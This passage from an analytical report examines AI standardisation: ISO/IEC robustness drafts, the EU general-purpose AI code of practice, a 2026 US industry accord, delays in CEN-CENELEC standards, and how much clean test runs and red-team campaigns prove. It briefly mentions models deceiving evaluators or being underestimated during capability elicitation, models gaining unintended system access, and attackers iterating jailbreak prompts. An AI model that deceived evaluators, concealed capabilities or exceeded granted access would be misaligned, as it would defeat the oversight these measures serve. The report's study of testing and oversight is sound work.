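The same network is stable when ε is 0.1 and unstable when it is 0.2, so the result depends on the choice of ε. Part 2 describes how the assessor can select and apply a proof method but gives no value for ε. Whoever specifies the system must supply that value and also define the expected response in detail beforehand. The proof applies only to small changes to the chosen pictures, so it would not cover a repainted factory floor, which changes thousands of pixels by a large amount.

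Part 3 allows a wider search without the guarantee. The draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) requires the organisation to define the domain, the range of inputs the system is meant to handle, and to decide whether it is assessing robustness inside or outside that domain. For a speech recogniser built for the German spoken in Germany, background noise falls inside the domain and Austrian German outside it.

The organisation then lists the perturbations, the changes the system should tolerate. It can identify them by dividing the domain into categories, such as weather, lighting and road surface for driving. It can also study failures in the field, which may reveal kinds of perturbation nobody had considered. Testers measure the effect of each perturbation separately where possible, then the effects of meaningful combinations.

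For these measurements the draft describes five families of methods.

- Testers can measure the drop in performance between normal and altered conditions. If the speech recogniser gets 94% of words right in the German of Germany and 87% in Austrian German, the drop is 7 percentage points.
- They can make a specific change and count how often the system responds wrongly. For example, they might swap neighbouring letters in a text and see whether its classification changes. They don't need to know the right classification, since they are only comparing the system's two answers.
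- They can estimate the probability that the system will violate a robustness property, using simulations designed to find rare failures.
- They can estimate the smallest change to an input that would alter the network's decision.
- They can analyse the geometry of the network's outputs, on the theory that a simpler shape goes with greater robustness.

ISO/IEC recommend the last two only for comparing networks, because neither gives an absolute measure of robustness. For the other three, someone must set a threshold before the assessment, taking into account the task, the domain, the use and existing good practice. The system counts as robust if its result is below the threshold. The speech recogniser passes with a threshold of 10 percentage points but fails with a threshold of 5.

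The draft gives no values for these limits and does not specify who sets them. The organisation defines the domain, the perturbations and the expected behaviour, so in practice it will usually set the threshold too, and it must document and justify its choice. If it has not set a threshold at the start of the project, it may do so during development, based on a baseline evaluation of performance. A developer could therefore measure the network, find a drop of 7 points, and then justify a limit of 8.

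Passing the performance-drop test may also mean less than a buyer expects. If the limit is 5 points, a recogniser that falls from 60% to 58% passes and one that falls from 94% to 87% fails, though most users would prefer the second in both conditions. ISO/IEC treat performance as a separate property from robustness, so a buyer needs both results.

The draft still requires the organisation to state what it claims, to use data that represent the domain, and to document how it obtained them. If engineers move the network to different hardware that changes its arithmetic, they should check that it still meets the thresholds. Once the system is in use, the organisation must keep collecting representative data and repeat the assessment, at a frequency that depends on the risk. An assessor can check all of this, but one who thinks a threshold is too generous can only dispute the justification for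 it.

Testing also still depends partly on understanding. ISO/IEC reserve the method of making a specific change for phenomena people understand well enough to model. Testers can simulate typing errors because they know what typing errors look like. They do not have to know why the network mishandles these errors, but they do have to think of them or learn of them from a failure in use.

### Evaluations of general-purpose models

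Even the first step of that procedure is difficult for a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, because its maker cannot easily define the inputs it is meant to handle. People use the same model to write software, discuss their health and plan holidays. The AI Act places obligations on the providers of such models, with stricter ones for the most capable models, which it classes as posing systemic risk. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help providers comply. The code's Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to providers of the most advanced models, a group the Commission describes as small. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects these companies to test and secure their models.

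The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) states that providers will often need to adopt "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the systemic risk. The chapter relies mainly on this principle and contains no fixed test. Its glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, beyond accepted best practice. This is more demanding than the Commission's request for standards on high-risk systems, which defines the term as accepted good practice.

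The principle applies to elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. If a model answers clumsily when an evaluator asks for help with a cyberattack, it may lack the ability, or the evaluator may have asked badly. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the code's requirements. Evaluators must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, minimise the risk of underestimating the model or being deceived by it, and match the resources of likely attackers and the way people will use the model. They can give the model more computing time, better tools, additional training or more carefully written instructions.

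These choices can change a result substantially. The institute, which campaigns on AI risk, found that some companies report tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as "pass@5", which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each task on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent. Its expected score is 20% with one attempt and about 67% with five, because the chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Two competent evaluators could report either figure for the same model. A conventional standard would fix the number of attempts. The code instead requires evaluators to keep up with the best current practice. This is sensible in a field where methods change every few months, but it leaves an assessor to decide what that practice is.

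Providers must also engage qualified independent evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions, one for models already shown to be comparably safe and one for providers that cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The evaluators must receive adequate access, which can include the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safety restrictions. This is more access than a laboratory needs to test a relief valve, and with it evaluators can try to find out why a model behaves as it does as well as measure how it performs.

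Each provider defines the level of systemic risk it would accept and then determines whether its model meets its own criteria. Much of the rest of the chapter covers process and documentation. Commitment 8, for example, requires a provider to allocate responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and assuring risk. Even this requirement was unclear enough that the European Commission published a separate study on how to interpret it, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026).

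Technical standards may eventually replace the code. The two have different legal effects, although the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes them as similar kinds of practical tool. A provider may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but only a harmonised standard brings the presumption of conformity. Article 40 of the AI Act provides for requests for standards on general-purpose models "as applicable", but the Commission's request on high-risk systems does not cover the obligations for these models. Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex in November that the Commission was delaying such standards to try out the code first, and that companies might lack legal certainty until at least 2030. There was no public sign of a request by October 2026.

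### The US accord of September 2026

In the United States, companies have agreed to be audited before anyone has settled what the auditors will check. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that it is voluntary. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), describes four layers of control:

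1. Internal controls monitor models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and prevent them from gaining unintended access to technical systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the team and the auditor.

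Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method. The signatories are to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. A standards committee normally includes people from outside the industry and invites comments on its drafts, but six companies meeting among themselves do neither. Crowell & Moring add that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development.

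The White House has since announced dates, according to Reuters in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, and will aim for the board committees to meet by the same date. The auditors may therefore start work a month before there is an agreed minimum to audit against. The standards will apply to a company's controls, which suggests process requirements. They could also limit what a model may do, but the announcement did not mention any such limits.

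### Where the thresholds are missing

Sorted by kind of clause, the documents look like this:

| Document | Process | Documentation | Measurement method | Pass threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Risk and impact assessment, audit, review | Policy, controls, reasons for omissions | Organisation chooses | Organisation chooses |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Recommendations only | Recommendations only | None | None |
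| ISO/IEC 42119 series | Planning and designing tests | Test records | General techniques | Left to the user |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 (draft) | Assessment at each stage of life | Domain, data, thresholds, justification | Five families of methods | Required, but without a value |
| EN 304 223 | Training, threat analysis, testing | Audit trail, data sources | None | None |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Voluntary practices | Reporting of results | Benchmark evaluation | None |
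| EU code, safety chapter | Evaluation, outside evaluators | Risk framework, model reports | State of the art | Provider chooses |
| US accord | Controls, audit, board oversight | Reports to the board | None agreed yet | None agreed yet |

Measurement methods are becoming more detailed, especially for robustness and language models, but none of these documents sets a numerical threshold that an AI system's behaviour must meet.

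The usual argument for leaving such figures out of general standards is that a tolerable error rate depends on the use. Bisconti and Galisai would leave thresholds to sector standards for this reason. The JRC accepts that standards may be unable to prescribe accuracy thresholds for every high-risk system. It wants standards to require providers to prove that their chosen metrics and thresholds are appropriate, and it expects standards on particular technologies, such as computer vision, to give more specific guidance.

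EU specifications for HIV tests show that regulators can set demanding thresholds for a narrow product with a known purpose. A threshold that a company chooses for itself also has some value if the company must publish it before testing, because customers can then compare products and auditors can detect later changes.

Generality cannot fully explain the missing thresholds. IEC 61508 applies to many industries and still contains numerical targets, because its four levels allow for differences in risk. A committee could easily copy that table into an AI standard, but specifying what to count would be harder. "No more than 1 missed pedestrian in 1,000" means little until someone defines which pedestrians, in what light and at what distance. Nobody can calculate the rate from the network's parts, as engineers can for a system made of a pressure sensor and a valve. These measurement problems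 partly explain why the thresholds are missing.

Sector standards have not supplied many figures either, and those for road vehicles leave much of the choice to car makers. A developer referred by the general standard to a sector standard may therefore still have to rely on its own judgement. The provider of a general-purpose model has no single sector's standard to consult, since it sells the same model to hospitals, banks and schools. The only pass mark under the code is the set of acceptance criteria that the provider writes for itself.

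## The European attempt to write standards for the AI Act

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. In May 2023, before the AI Act was law, the European Commission requested standards for high-risk AI systems in ten areas by April 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026. By that update, only one of the standards, on how a company manages quality, had gained legal effect. Work on accuracy and robustness had restarted two months earlier as two new projects.

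### What the Commission asked for

The Act became law in 2024, and the Commission then had to revise its request to match the final text. Its *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) kept the 2023 list of standards and updated the detailed requirements.

It defines accuracy broadly, as a system's capability to perform the task its developers designed it for. For a system that marks school essays, one possible measure of accuracy is the share of essays on which it agrees with a human examiner. But the system could agree on most essays and still do the job badly, for instance by marking down every pupil who writes in an unusual style. The Commission wanted metrics for particular kinds of system, measured against "suitably defined levels", but only "where justified", so JTC 21 could conclude that no numbers were justified.

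The Commission wrote only two sentences on robustness, requesting specifications that cover everything in Article 15(4) of the Act. It also left open what kind of requirement to write. The preamble describes harmonised standards as performance-based, but the annex allows specifications based on technology, processes or methods. A committee could therefore write mostly process requirements and still argue that it had complied with the annex.

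### What "robustness" has to mean

Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. A committee has to settle several questions about what this means before it can write a test for it.

The boundary between robustness and security is unclear. Researchers use "robustness" for both accidental and deliberate disturbances, but the Act covers deliberate attacks in Article 15(5), and the Commission asked for a separate cybersecurity standard to address them. A car's camera system might misread a road sign because mud hides part of it, or because a vandal has put a sticker of the same shape in the same place. The first is a robustness failure and the second a security failure, although the network receives nearly the same image. Two standards could set different requirements for the same weakness, or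 the drafters of each could leave it to the other. The Commission told CEN and CENELEC to keep the standards coherent but did not define the boundary.

The drafters must also decide whether to test the model or the whole product. The Act allows providers to achieve robustness through technical redundancy, such as a backup or a fail-safe plan. The maker of a factory camera system could add a light barrier and call the system robust, even if the model still fails when someone repaints the floor. This is sensible for a machine that can stop safely, but software that ranks job applicants has no equivalent safe stop. Its usual backup is a person, who may not notice that the ranking is wrong.

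The Act also requires systems to perform consistently throughout their life cycle. If a system finds 95% of tumours in one hospital and 88% in another with older scanners, someone has to decide whether that is inconsistent. When systems continue to learn in use, their outputs can also shape the data they learn from. Police software that sends patrols to one district will lead to more recorded crime there, and if it learns from those records, it will send even more patrols. Article 15(4) requires providers to reduce the risk of such feedback loops as far as possible, but again gives no figure.

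JTC 21 could settle most of this by agreement, without anyone knowing how a neural network works. That includes the size of an acceptable drop in performance, which is a judgement about risk. But the committee needs evidence to decide which disturbances a test must include for a pass to be any guide to how the system will behave in service. The phrase "as resilient as possible" does not help, because a provider can nearly always add more training data. As Pouget warned, the drafters also have no settled practice to fall back on, and ISO/IEC's own robustness draft leaves the organisation to set the limits.

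### Two missed deadlines

In September 2024, the month after the Act entered into force, CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays to the Commission. JTC 21 had also declined to develop two of the key standards jointly with ISO/IEC, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). (ETUC is the European Trade Union Confederation, which provides the secretariat for a newsletter on the committee's work.)

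Adopting international standards would have saved drafting time, but the European Commission did not want European standards to build on international ones that were incompatible with the Act's purpose and approach. It examined ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard, as a possible way to meet Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system. The Commission later told the European Ombudsman that it had ruled the standard unsuitable because the standard and the Act differed fundamentally in their concept of risk and in the aim of the management system.

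In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts against a checklist agreed between the Commission and CEN-CENELEC. Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. Its requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of the company. The officials found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope.

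A month later, in *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) looked mainly at how the companies that would have to use the planned standards, especially start-ups and small firms, were dealing with them. They held in-depth interviews with 23 leading European organisations that develop AI applications, including the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. They also described the status of the draft standards.

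Such interviews can reveal practical problems that a drafting committee has overlooked. But a sample of 23 leading organisations cannot show how common those problems are, and it may miss the small firms least able to cope. Companies that face a new law also have an interest in later deadlines and lighter requirements. Kilian and colleagues are therefore a better source on how the delay affected providers than on its causes inside JTC 21.

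CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline for the standards. On 23 June the Commission adopted the revised request, explaining that the subject was technically complex and novel. It set a new deadline of 31 August, which they also missed. This had left them less than ten weeks, and the request gave them two months of that time just to submit an updated work programme.

### The fast track of October 2025

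In mid-October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures, intended to make the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, the boards asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of experts already active in the work. The group would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for information and final comments.

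The boards also shortened the voting. National bodies normally vote on a draft at the enquiry, where they also comment on it, and again in a formal vote on the revised text. Under the new measures, JTC 21 could skip the formal vote if the enquiry was positive. It would then deal with the comments in the next version of the standard, which it would start immediately after publishing the first. This saves months, but companies could start working to a text with faults that national bodies had already pointed out.

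### The quality management standard

The draft quality management standard, prEN 18286, went to enquiry that autumn. ISO 9001 includes customers' expectations in its concept of quality, whereas CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025) defines quality as fulfilling regulatory requirements, which here means complying with the AI Act.

The draft has clauses on identifying the applicable legal requirements, assigning responsibilities, verifying and validating systems, controlling changes, monitoring products already on the market and reporting serious incidents. Providers set their own quality objectives. They may verify a requirement by testing, calculating the result another way or reviewing documents. Where fundamental rights are at stake, they can consult the people affected or independent experts.

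An annex describes how the standard relates to the other harmonised standards, and the quality system depends heavily on them. The quality system can require a company to check that its camera system is accurate enough, but "accurate enough" has to be defined elsewhere.

The enquiry closed at the end of January 2026, and the draft failed. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that the draft had too little support, both by number of national members and when votes were weighted by population. The draft drew 1,288 comments. The project editor proposed a response to each, and the experts scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March to discuss requests to reconsider those responses.

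Because the enquiry had failed, the text did not qualify for the shortcut, and a revised version went to a formal vote. The vote closed on 11 June, according to the catalogue entry for CEN's *EN 18286* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026) gives 12 July as the date of adoption. The catalogue entry lists 4 August as the publication date, but the standard was out by 30 July, when CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced that it had been published.

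The standard gained legal effect in October. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) reports that the Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and that the standard became applicable on 14 October. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The Parliament's research note dates the standard's publication to October, which matches the date of the citation but not the release of the text.

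*Horizon Scanner* (2026), by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that a provider who implements EN 18286 gains the presumption of conformity with Article 17. The presumption does not extend to the articles on accuracy, robustness or human oversight.

### Acceptable risk in the draft of May 2026

The draft on risk management, prEN 18228, went to enquiry with a text dated May 2026. It addresses one of the JRC's main complaints about international standards by covering risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights and expressly excluding risks to the organisation itself. It defines risk in terms of the probability and severity of harm.

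CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Each provider needs a policy for setting these criteria, and an annex discusses the objective evidence supporting them. As with ISO/IEC 42001, two companies could choose very different limits and both conform.

This is normal in product safety. The draft takes its definition of a risk management file from ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, which also leaves acceptable levels of risk to the manufacturer. But medical device makers can sometimes find a number elsewhere, as makers of HIV tests do in the EU specifications. For high-risk AI, the obvious place for such numbers would be the standards on accuracy and robustness.

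Fundamental rights make the criteria harder to write. An engineer can count burns from a faulty heater and estimate how severe they are. It is much less clear what rate of unfair treatment of older job applicants would be acceptable, and discrimination law may not allow such a trade-off. The draft has an annex on fundamental rights, with one part on how their protection varies and another on criteria for interference with them.

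### The accuracy and robustness draft

JTC 21 had planned to cover accuracy and robustness in a single document, prEN 18229-2. The Serbian standards institute's catalogue entry, *prSRPS EN 18229-2* (ISS, 2025), says the document contains high-level requirements on foundational aspects of trustworthy AI.

The draft seemed close to completion in early 2026. The editor had answered the experts' comments in December. The working group considered the remaining objections on 28 and 30 January and was due to send its final version to the Commission in February, the last step before the enquiry.

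On 4 August, however, work began on two new projects that divide the subject. DIN, the German standards body, lists them in its *AI trustworthiness framework* as Part 4, on accuracy, and Part 5, on robustness. The description of Part 4 on StandICT.eu's page of the same title is much like that of the old draft, covering terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector.

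Neither these entries nor any other public source explains the split. The split matches the Commission's request, which lists accuracy and robustness separately. It would also be consistent with a Commission objection to the February text or a plan to publish one half before the other. The committee's minutes might show the reason, but they are not public.

The known progress of the main drafts is as follows:

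| Document | Subject | Step reached |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in the Official Journal, October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Enquiry draft, May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Final working-group version sent to the Commission, early 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Due to go to the Commission by 15 June 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | Due to go to the Commission by 15 June 2026 |
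| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | New project, August 2026 |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | New project, August 2026 |

In October, the Parliament's researchers still described everything except EN 18286 as under development. The Commission's request, as adopted in June 2025, expires on 28 February 2027, less than seven months after the two newest projects began.

### Legislators postpone the high-risk rules

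The original Act gave providers of high-risk systems two or three years to prepare, so the rules would have begun to apply in August 2026 and August 2027. In the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, legislators moved both dates. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* gives the new ones:

- 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses in areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure
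- 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in products already covered by EU sectoral law.

Providers gained 16 months in the first case and a year in the second. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council followed on 29 June. (The Parliament's research note gives 29 May as the adoption date, which conflicts with this record.) The regulation is dated 8 July, and the European Union published it on 24 July, nine days before the first high-risk rules would have applied.

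The change was made partly because standards were missing and partly, according to the Parliament's researchers, because national authorities were being set up slowly. Without standards, a provider would have had to decide for itself what phrases such as "as resilient as possible" meant, then defend that interpretation to a national authority that might not yet have been set up.

Postponement also disadvantages the people the rules are meant to protect. High-risk systems already in service on the new dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company that puts a tool for screening job applicants into service in 2027 may therefore be able to keep it outside the rules as long as its design does not change significantly. The position for public authorities is less clear.

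Article 41 of the Act also allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" when harmonised standards are missing or inadequate. In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any, although it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. Common specifications would not need the votes of national bodies, but the officials writing them would still have to decide which disturbances to test.

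### The Ombudsman and the closed meetings

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman about how the standards were being written. It argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law, so the public should be able to see the minutes and learn whom the drafters work for. It also claimed that a few large companies dominated the work. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September.

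The Commission replied that seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21 but did not draft or vote. It could not disclose who employed the experts because it did not know. The committee's online platform identifies only the national body that appointed each expert, and a code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about one another.

The Commission also said that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal publishes its reference. The Court of Justice had ruled in 2024 that the public interest justified access to harmonised standards. The Commission argued that this ruling did not extend to drafts, agendas or minutes, whose release would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. In an April 2026 letter, published as the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*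 (2026), Anjinho noted that the Court had not decided that point and asked for a meeting to discuss it.

On whether industry dominates JTC 21, the Commission cited a spring 2025 survey, which found that civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Of the 195 people eligible, 146 replied, and ETUC warns that the answers may not be fully representative. The survey also counted people rather than hours worked, and a company that pays someone to attend every meeting may have far more influence than a volunteer who reads only some of the drafts.

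Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026) records that she found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that the standards undergo meaningful review before the Commission approves them. But she encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more openness and made several suggestions. Her office publicised these two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

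By then most of the programme had taken place out of public view. A contributor to the AI Standards Hub, who built a website to track the drafts, wrote that getting a clear picture had required insider access or piecing together fragments of minutes and work programmes. Outsiders therefore have to infer the causes of the delay from the order of events and the few official explanations.

### Why the standards are late

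Pouget predicted that standards for neural networks might never be finished because the knowledge to write them was missing. But very little in the quality management standard depends on how a neural network works, and its drafters had existing standards to follow. The draft includes annexes that match its clauses to those of ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001. The standard still appeared 15 months after the original deadline, so missing knowledge cannot be the main reason for its delay.

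The consensus rules explain part of the delay. National bodies from 34 countries, seven of them outside the EU, belong to CEN and CENELEC. The failed enquiry led to a revision, a round of meetings and a second vote, and publication came about six months after the enquiry closed. But the draft went to enquiry only after both deadlines had passed, so the vote cannot explain why JTC 21 missed them. Disagreement within the working groups may have been a cause, but only their records would show how much time it took.

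The timetable was probably a larger factor. Work under the request began before the Act was final, and the drafters had about nine months between the Act's entry into force and the April 2025 deadline. Even a committee working on a well-understood subject might have struggled to write interlocking standards for ten areas in that time.

The emphasis on fundamental rights added work that engineers rarely do, and it is a large part of why the committee could not simply adopt the international standards. It also required lawyers, engineers and civil society groups to agree on what interference with a right would be acceptable, a question that better knowledge of neural networks would not have resolved.

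A shortage of experts is plausible but harder to establish. JTC 21 has nearly 200 participants, which is not a small number, though not all of them necessarily write text. The technical boards chose to speed up the work with a small group of already active participants, which suggests that they saw coordination as more urgent than recruitment. Civil society and small-business organisations do report difficulty taking part in European standardisation generally, because the work is long and costly and few people have the skills.

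The main evidence that missing technical knowledge has held up the programme is where the work has stalled. The organisational standard is finished, the risk standard lets providers decide what levels of risk are acceptable, and the two subjects that most need a measurement of the model's behaviour are the programme's newest projects. The Commission's description of the subject as technically complex and novel also supports this explanation, as does its 2025 complaint about the level of detail in the technical requirements. This pattern is what one would expect if nobody knew which tests to require, but it could also arise if the companies involved resisted precise requirements, or if the committee worked first on the document that every provider would need.

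The history of prEN 18229-2 doesn't settle the matter either. The working group agreed on a final text about accuracy and robustness in early 2026, but a committee can usually reach agreement by making its requirements general enough. The drafts of Parts 4 and 5 will be better evidence. If they contain tests that would lead two laboratories to the same verdict on the same system, the delay was largely a matter of procedure and time. If they again let the provider choose the disturbances and the limits, the committee will have met its deadline without answering the technical question.

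## How much a run of successful tests can prove

Even if the new European drafts on accuracy and robustness contained a precise test and a pass mark, a provider whose system passed would need to know what failure rate that result supports. That rate is easy to derive statistically, but the derivation depends on strong assumptions.

### The zero-failure bound

If a system has probability p of failing on any one use, its chance of passing n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A system that fails on average once in 100 uses has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests, so passing them all does little to rule out that failure rate. Its chance of passing 299 tests is just under 5%.

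Assessors often choose 5% as the cut-off. They find the failure rate at which a clean run would have had exactly that chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When a system passes n independent tests without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate at 95% confidence is the rate p that would have given it a 5% chance of passing them all. Any system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of doing so. For large n, p is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

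| Clean tests | Failure rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 299 | Below 1 in 100 |
| 2,995 | Below 1 in 1,000 |
| 29,956 | Below 1 in 10,000 |
| About 3 million | Below 1 in 1 million |

The 95% describes the test procedure. If assessors ran 2,995 tests on each of many systems that fail once in 1,000 uses, about 5% of those systems would pass every test. The 95% is not the probability that a particular system is good enough, which also depends on what the assessor knew beforehand. One failure in 3,000 tests supports only the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 630. An assessor who wants to allow for one failure and still claim a rate below 1 in 1,000 has to plan about 4,740 tests.

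At a million uses a day, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 means 1,000 failures every day. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same multiplication to estimate failures in service from test results. The total depends on the definition of failure, so the paper repeats the calculation for harmful answers alone, then adds answers to requests the model should have refused, then adds gibberish. To claim less than one failure a day at this volume, a provider needs about 3 million tests without a failure, equivalent to three days of actual use with someone checking every answer.

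*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the formula to eight public test suites for language models, which have between 250 and 2,100 items. Seven are large enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 100, and none is large enough for 1 in 1,000. A model that produced harmful output once in 1,000 prompts would have a 59% chance of completing AdvBench, a widely cited suite of 520 prompts, without a failure. The comparison covers only the suites' size, since two of them do not measure harmful output.

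### Tests that differ from real use

The bound assumes that testers draw inputs from the same distribution as real use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates this with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Testing it on 900 cats and 100 dogs gives an accuracy of 94%, while testing it on 100 cats and 900 dogs gives 86%. With Germany's mix of about four cats for every three dogs, the accuracy is 90.7%.

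Running more tests of the same kind does not solve this problem. As Kaur points out, a system's failures may be concentrated in inputs that are common in use but almost absent from the tests. For example, testing a system on a million clean images of a grey factory floor puts no upper bound on its error rate after someone paints the floor green.

Makers state the system's operating conditions, meaning the range of uses, inputs and surroundings for which they claim it is safe. In driving and rail, these are called the operational design domain. Testers can use a list of conditions such as rain, darkness and tight curves to decide what to include, but the list does not show how often each occurs.

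Wiesbrock proposes adding those frequencies. For an automatic train, the modeller divides the track, signals, weather and people near the line into categories, such as calm, weak, moderate and strong wind, and estimates how common each is. The modeller also describes how the categories affect one another, for example that fewer pedestrians are out on rainy days. Software combines these estimates into one probability distribution, and testers draw random situations from it. Testers who already have results can weight them to match the distribution, as the two testers could have done with their cats and dogs.

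Ideally, the modeller keeps subdividing the categories until the system's failure rate is about the same throughout each one. Wiesbrock concedes that nobody can do this systematically with realistic resources, but argues that a rough model is better than none. The modeller also has to know or guess which features, such as floor colour, affect the network.

Errors in the estimated frequencies also cause errors in the result. Suppose a train's detector misses half the people it encounters in heavy snow at night and almost nobody otherwise. If those conditions account for 1 in 1,000 encounters, the detector misses about 1 person in 2,000. If the modeller put them at 1 in 10,000, the miss rate estimated from the tests would be about 1 in 20,000.

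An acceptable average failure rate can hide an unacceptable rate for one group. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a detector is allowed to miss at most 1 person in 100 million. It misses 1 in 10 billion people with light skin and 1 in 50 million with dark skin. If the two groups are the same size, its average is almost exactly at the limit. Wiesbrock would require the developer to demonstrate the rate for each group separately, which means running a full set of tests for each.

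### Users who look for failures

A frequency model is little help against people who are trying to make a system fail. Suppose that one prompt in 10 million gets a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon. A test of three million randomly drawn prompts would have a 74% chance of missing every such prompt. But attackers don't choose prompts at random. They try variations, learn from near misses and may post a successful prompt online, where thousands of people can copy it. The failure rate in service then depends on what attackers have discovered, and it can jump overnight even if the model hasn't changed.

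Red teams imitate such attackers, but assessors can't simply enter the number of prompts into the formula. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the last reply, has not run 100 independent tests, so Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial requires a new campaign with a different tester or a fresh random start.

How much a clean campaign proves depends on how often the procedure would break an unsafe model and how often it would break an acceptable one. In Kaur's illustrative figures, if the procedure breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a campaign that finds nothing multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. If it breaks 90% and 85%, the odds are multiplied by only 1.5. Laboratories could measure the success rate against unsafe models by attacking a model they know has the dangerous ability. They often build such models, but Kaur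 found that almost none publish the rate.

### Tests that repeat one another

Test writers often produce several prompts from one template, such as "Explain how to [do something harmful] for a novel I am writing". If a model handles one of these prompts well, it will probably handle the others well too, so each extra prompt adds less information than an independent one would.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The term m is the number of prompts per template, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results within a template, from 0 for none to 1 for identical results. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent prompts.

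Suppose 3,000 prompts come from 100 templates, with 30 prompts per template (m = 30). If the correlation between results from the same template (ρ) is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9, and the 3,000 prompts provide about as much information as 769 independent ones.

| Correlation within a template | Equivalent independent prompts | Failure rate supported by a clean run |
|---|---|---|
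| 0 | 3,000 | Below 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 769 | Below 1 in 260 |
| 0.5 | 194 | Below 1 in 65 |
| 1 | 100 | Below 1 in 34 |

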